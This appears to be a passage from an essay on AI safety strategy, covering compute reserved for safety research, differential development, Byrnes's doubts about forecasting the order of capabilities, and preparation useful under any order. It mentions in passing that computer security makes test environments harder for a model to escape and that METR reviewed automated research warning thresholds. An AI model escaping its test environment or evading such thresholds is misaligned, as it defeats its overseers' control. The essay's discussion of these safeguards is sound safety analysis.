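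Reserving computing power for safety research is less likely to speed up capabilities by accident, because computers running safety experiments aren't training a stronger model. When agents do the research, computing power also provides labour. At the $22 an hour Wen and colleagues paid, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours, or nearly 23 working years. The money would be largely wasted if agents can't yet do the work, since a thousand papers like the two that Kirgis's reviewers rejected would mostly create more work for reviewers. Promises to reserve computing power are also easy to abandon. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on superintelligence, and disbanded the team within a year.

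Buterin's proposal to build defensive tools first assumes that people can tell defence from attack. Chan and colleagues give a fairly clear case, in which AI that forecasts attacks arrives before AI that helps people make weapons. Cybersecurity is much less clear because, as ARTEX showed, a program that finds flaws is equally useful to a system's owner and to an intruder. Developers can reduce this risk by giving such a tool to the maintainers of important software some months before anyone else, but only if they can repair flaws as fast as the tool finds them.

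### The case against guessing the order

All four measures depend on guessing what will come first, and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can do this well. His *“Endgame safety” for AGI* criticises people who want to reach advanced AI sooner, on the theory that this leaves fewer unused computers for a sudden leap. To know that this helps, they would have to guess which bottlenecks will appear and in what order, for safety as well as capabilities, which he says "seems very difficult". One of them had called progress in neuroscience harmful because it would shorten the final stage. Byrnes replies that by the same logic it could be helpful, because it would make that stage start sooner.

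A commenter gave a counterexample. Suppose three companies have the best models today and one of them concentrates on safety, so a third of automated research goes to alignment. If five less careful companies catch up over the next two years, the share falls to an eighth, and starting sooner would have been better. The example is coherent, but it also depends on a guess, this time about which companies will catch up.

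Past forecasts support Byrnes's caution. In 2016 experts expected laundry robots decades before publishable mathematics, and Forethought quotes optimists about hypertext who thought in 1991 that it would struggle to reach as many readers as serious books. In 2025 METR asked eight AI forecasting experts how likely it was that progress would triple in speed for two years before 2029. Their median answer was 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. A doubling in speed at one company a year later doesn't prove these forecasts wrong, but it came early enough to make the 8% estimate look doubtful.

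Byrnes objects mainly to speeding up a dangerous technology in the hope that capabilities will arrive in a better order, not to differential development in general. He thinks early safety research can influence which kind of AI people build, but that this becomes very hard once everyone is racing along a known route.

Arvind Narayanan, one of Kirgis's co-authors and a critic of Moravec's paradox, would rather help society adapt to capabilities as they appear than predict them. This is sensible where new technology spreads slowly, as in hospitals and courts. It works less well when the technology's users are attackers or AI companies, which move much faster. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already take years to understand a technology and respond to it, so adapting in time requires preparing before anyone knows exactly what to prepare for.

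### What would help under any order

Some preparation is worthwhile whichever capability comes next. A simple test is whether the work would still be useful if the expected order were reversed.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies survey their safety and capabilities staff about how much AI speeds up their work, run controlled comparisons where possible, and track how they divide people and computers between the two kinds of research. If safety is falling behind, managers can move resources to it, and if it is ahead, they lose only the cost of the surveys. Outsiders also need access to the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold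 gives little warning if people realise only months later that a model has crossed it.

Ordinary computer security is useful on all three of Forethought's paths. It would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC saw in 2026, and it makes powerful models harder to steal and test environments harder for a model to escape.

Work that takes years of calendar time should start early, because adding researchers can't always speed it up. Byrnes's examples include developing new concepts, reaching agreement among experts and building complicated software tools. Passing laws and training inspectors also take years. Even if AI later does a hundred times as much research, it can't give an inspector five years of experience in a month.

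Other questions are less urgent. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do vastly more work on a question before anyone needs the answer, studying it today is worth about half as much. If the chance is 90%, studying it is worth about a tenth as much. This favours work needed soon, but an unusually important question can still deserve attention at half its value.

Safety researchers can also make their work easier to hand over to AI agents. Wehner suggests writing detailed research proposals and publishing failed experiments, which few people do now. A proposal that states what evidence would settle a question provides some of the judgement that Kirgis's agents lacked. If agents remain poor at research for longer than expected, a new doctoral student can use the same proposal.
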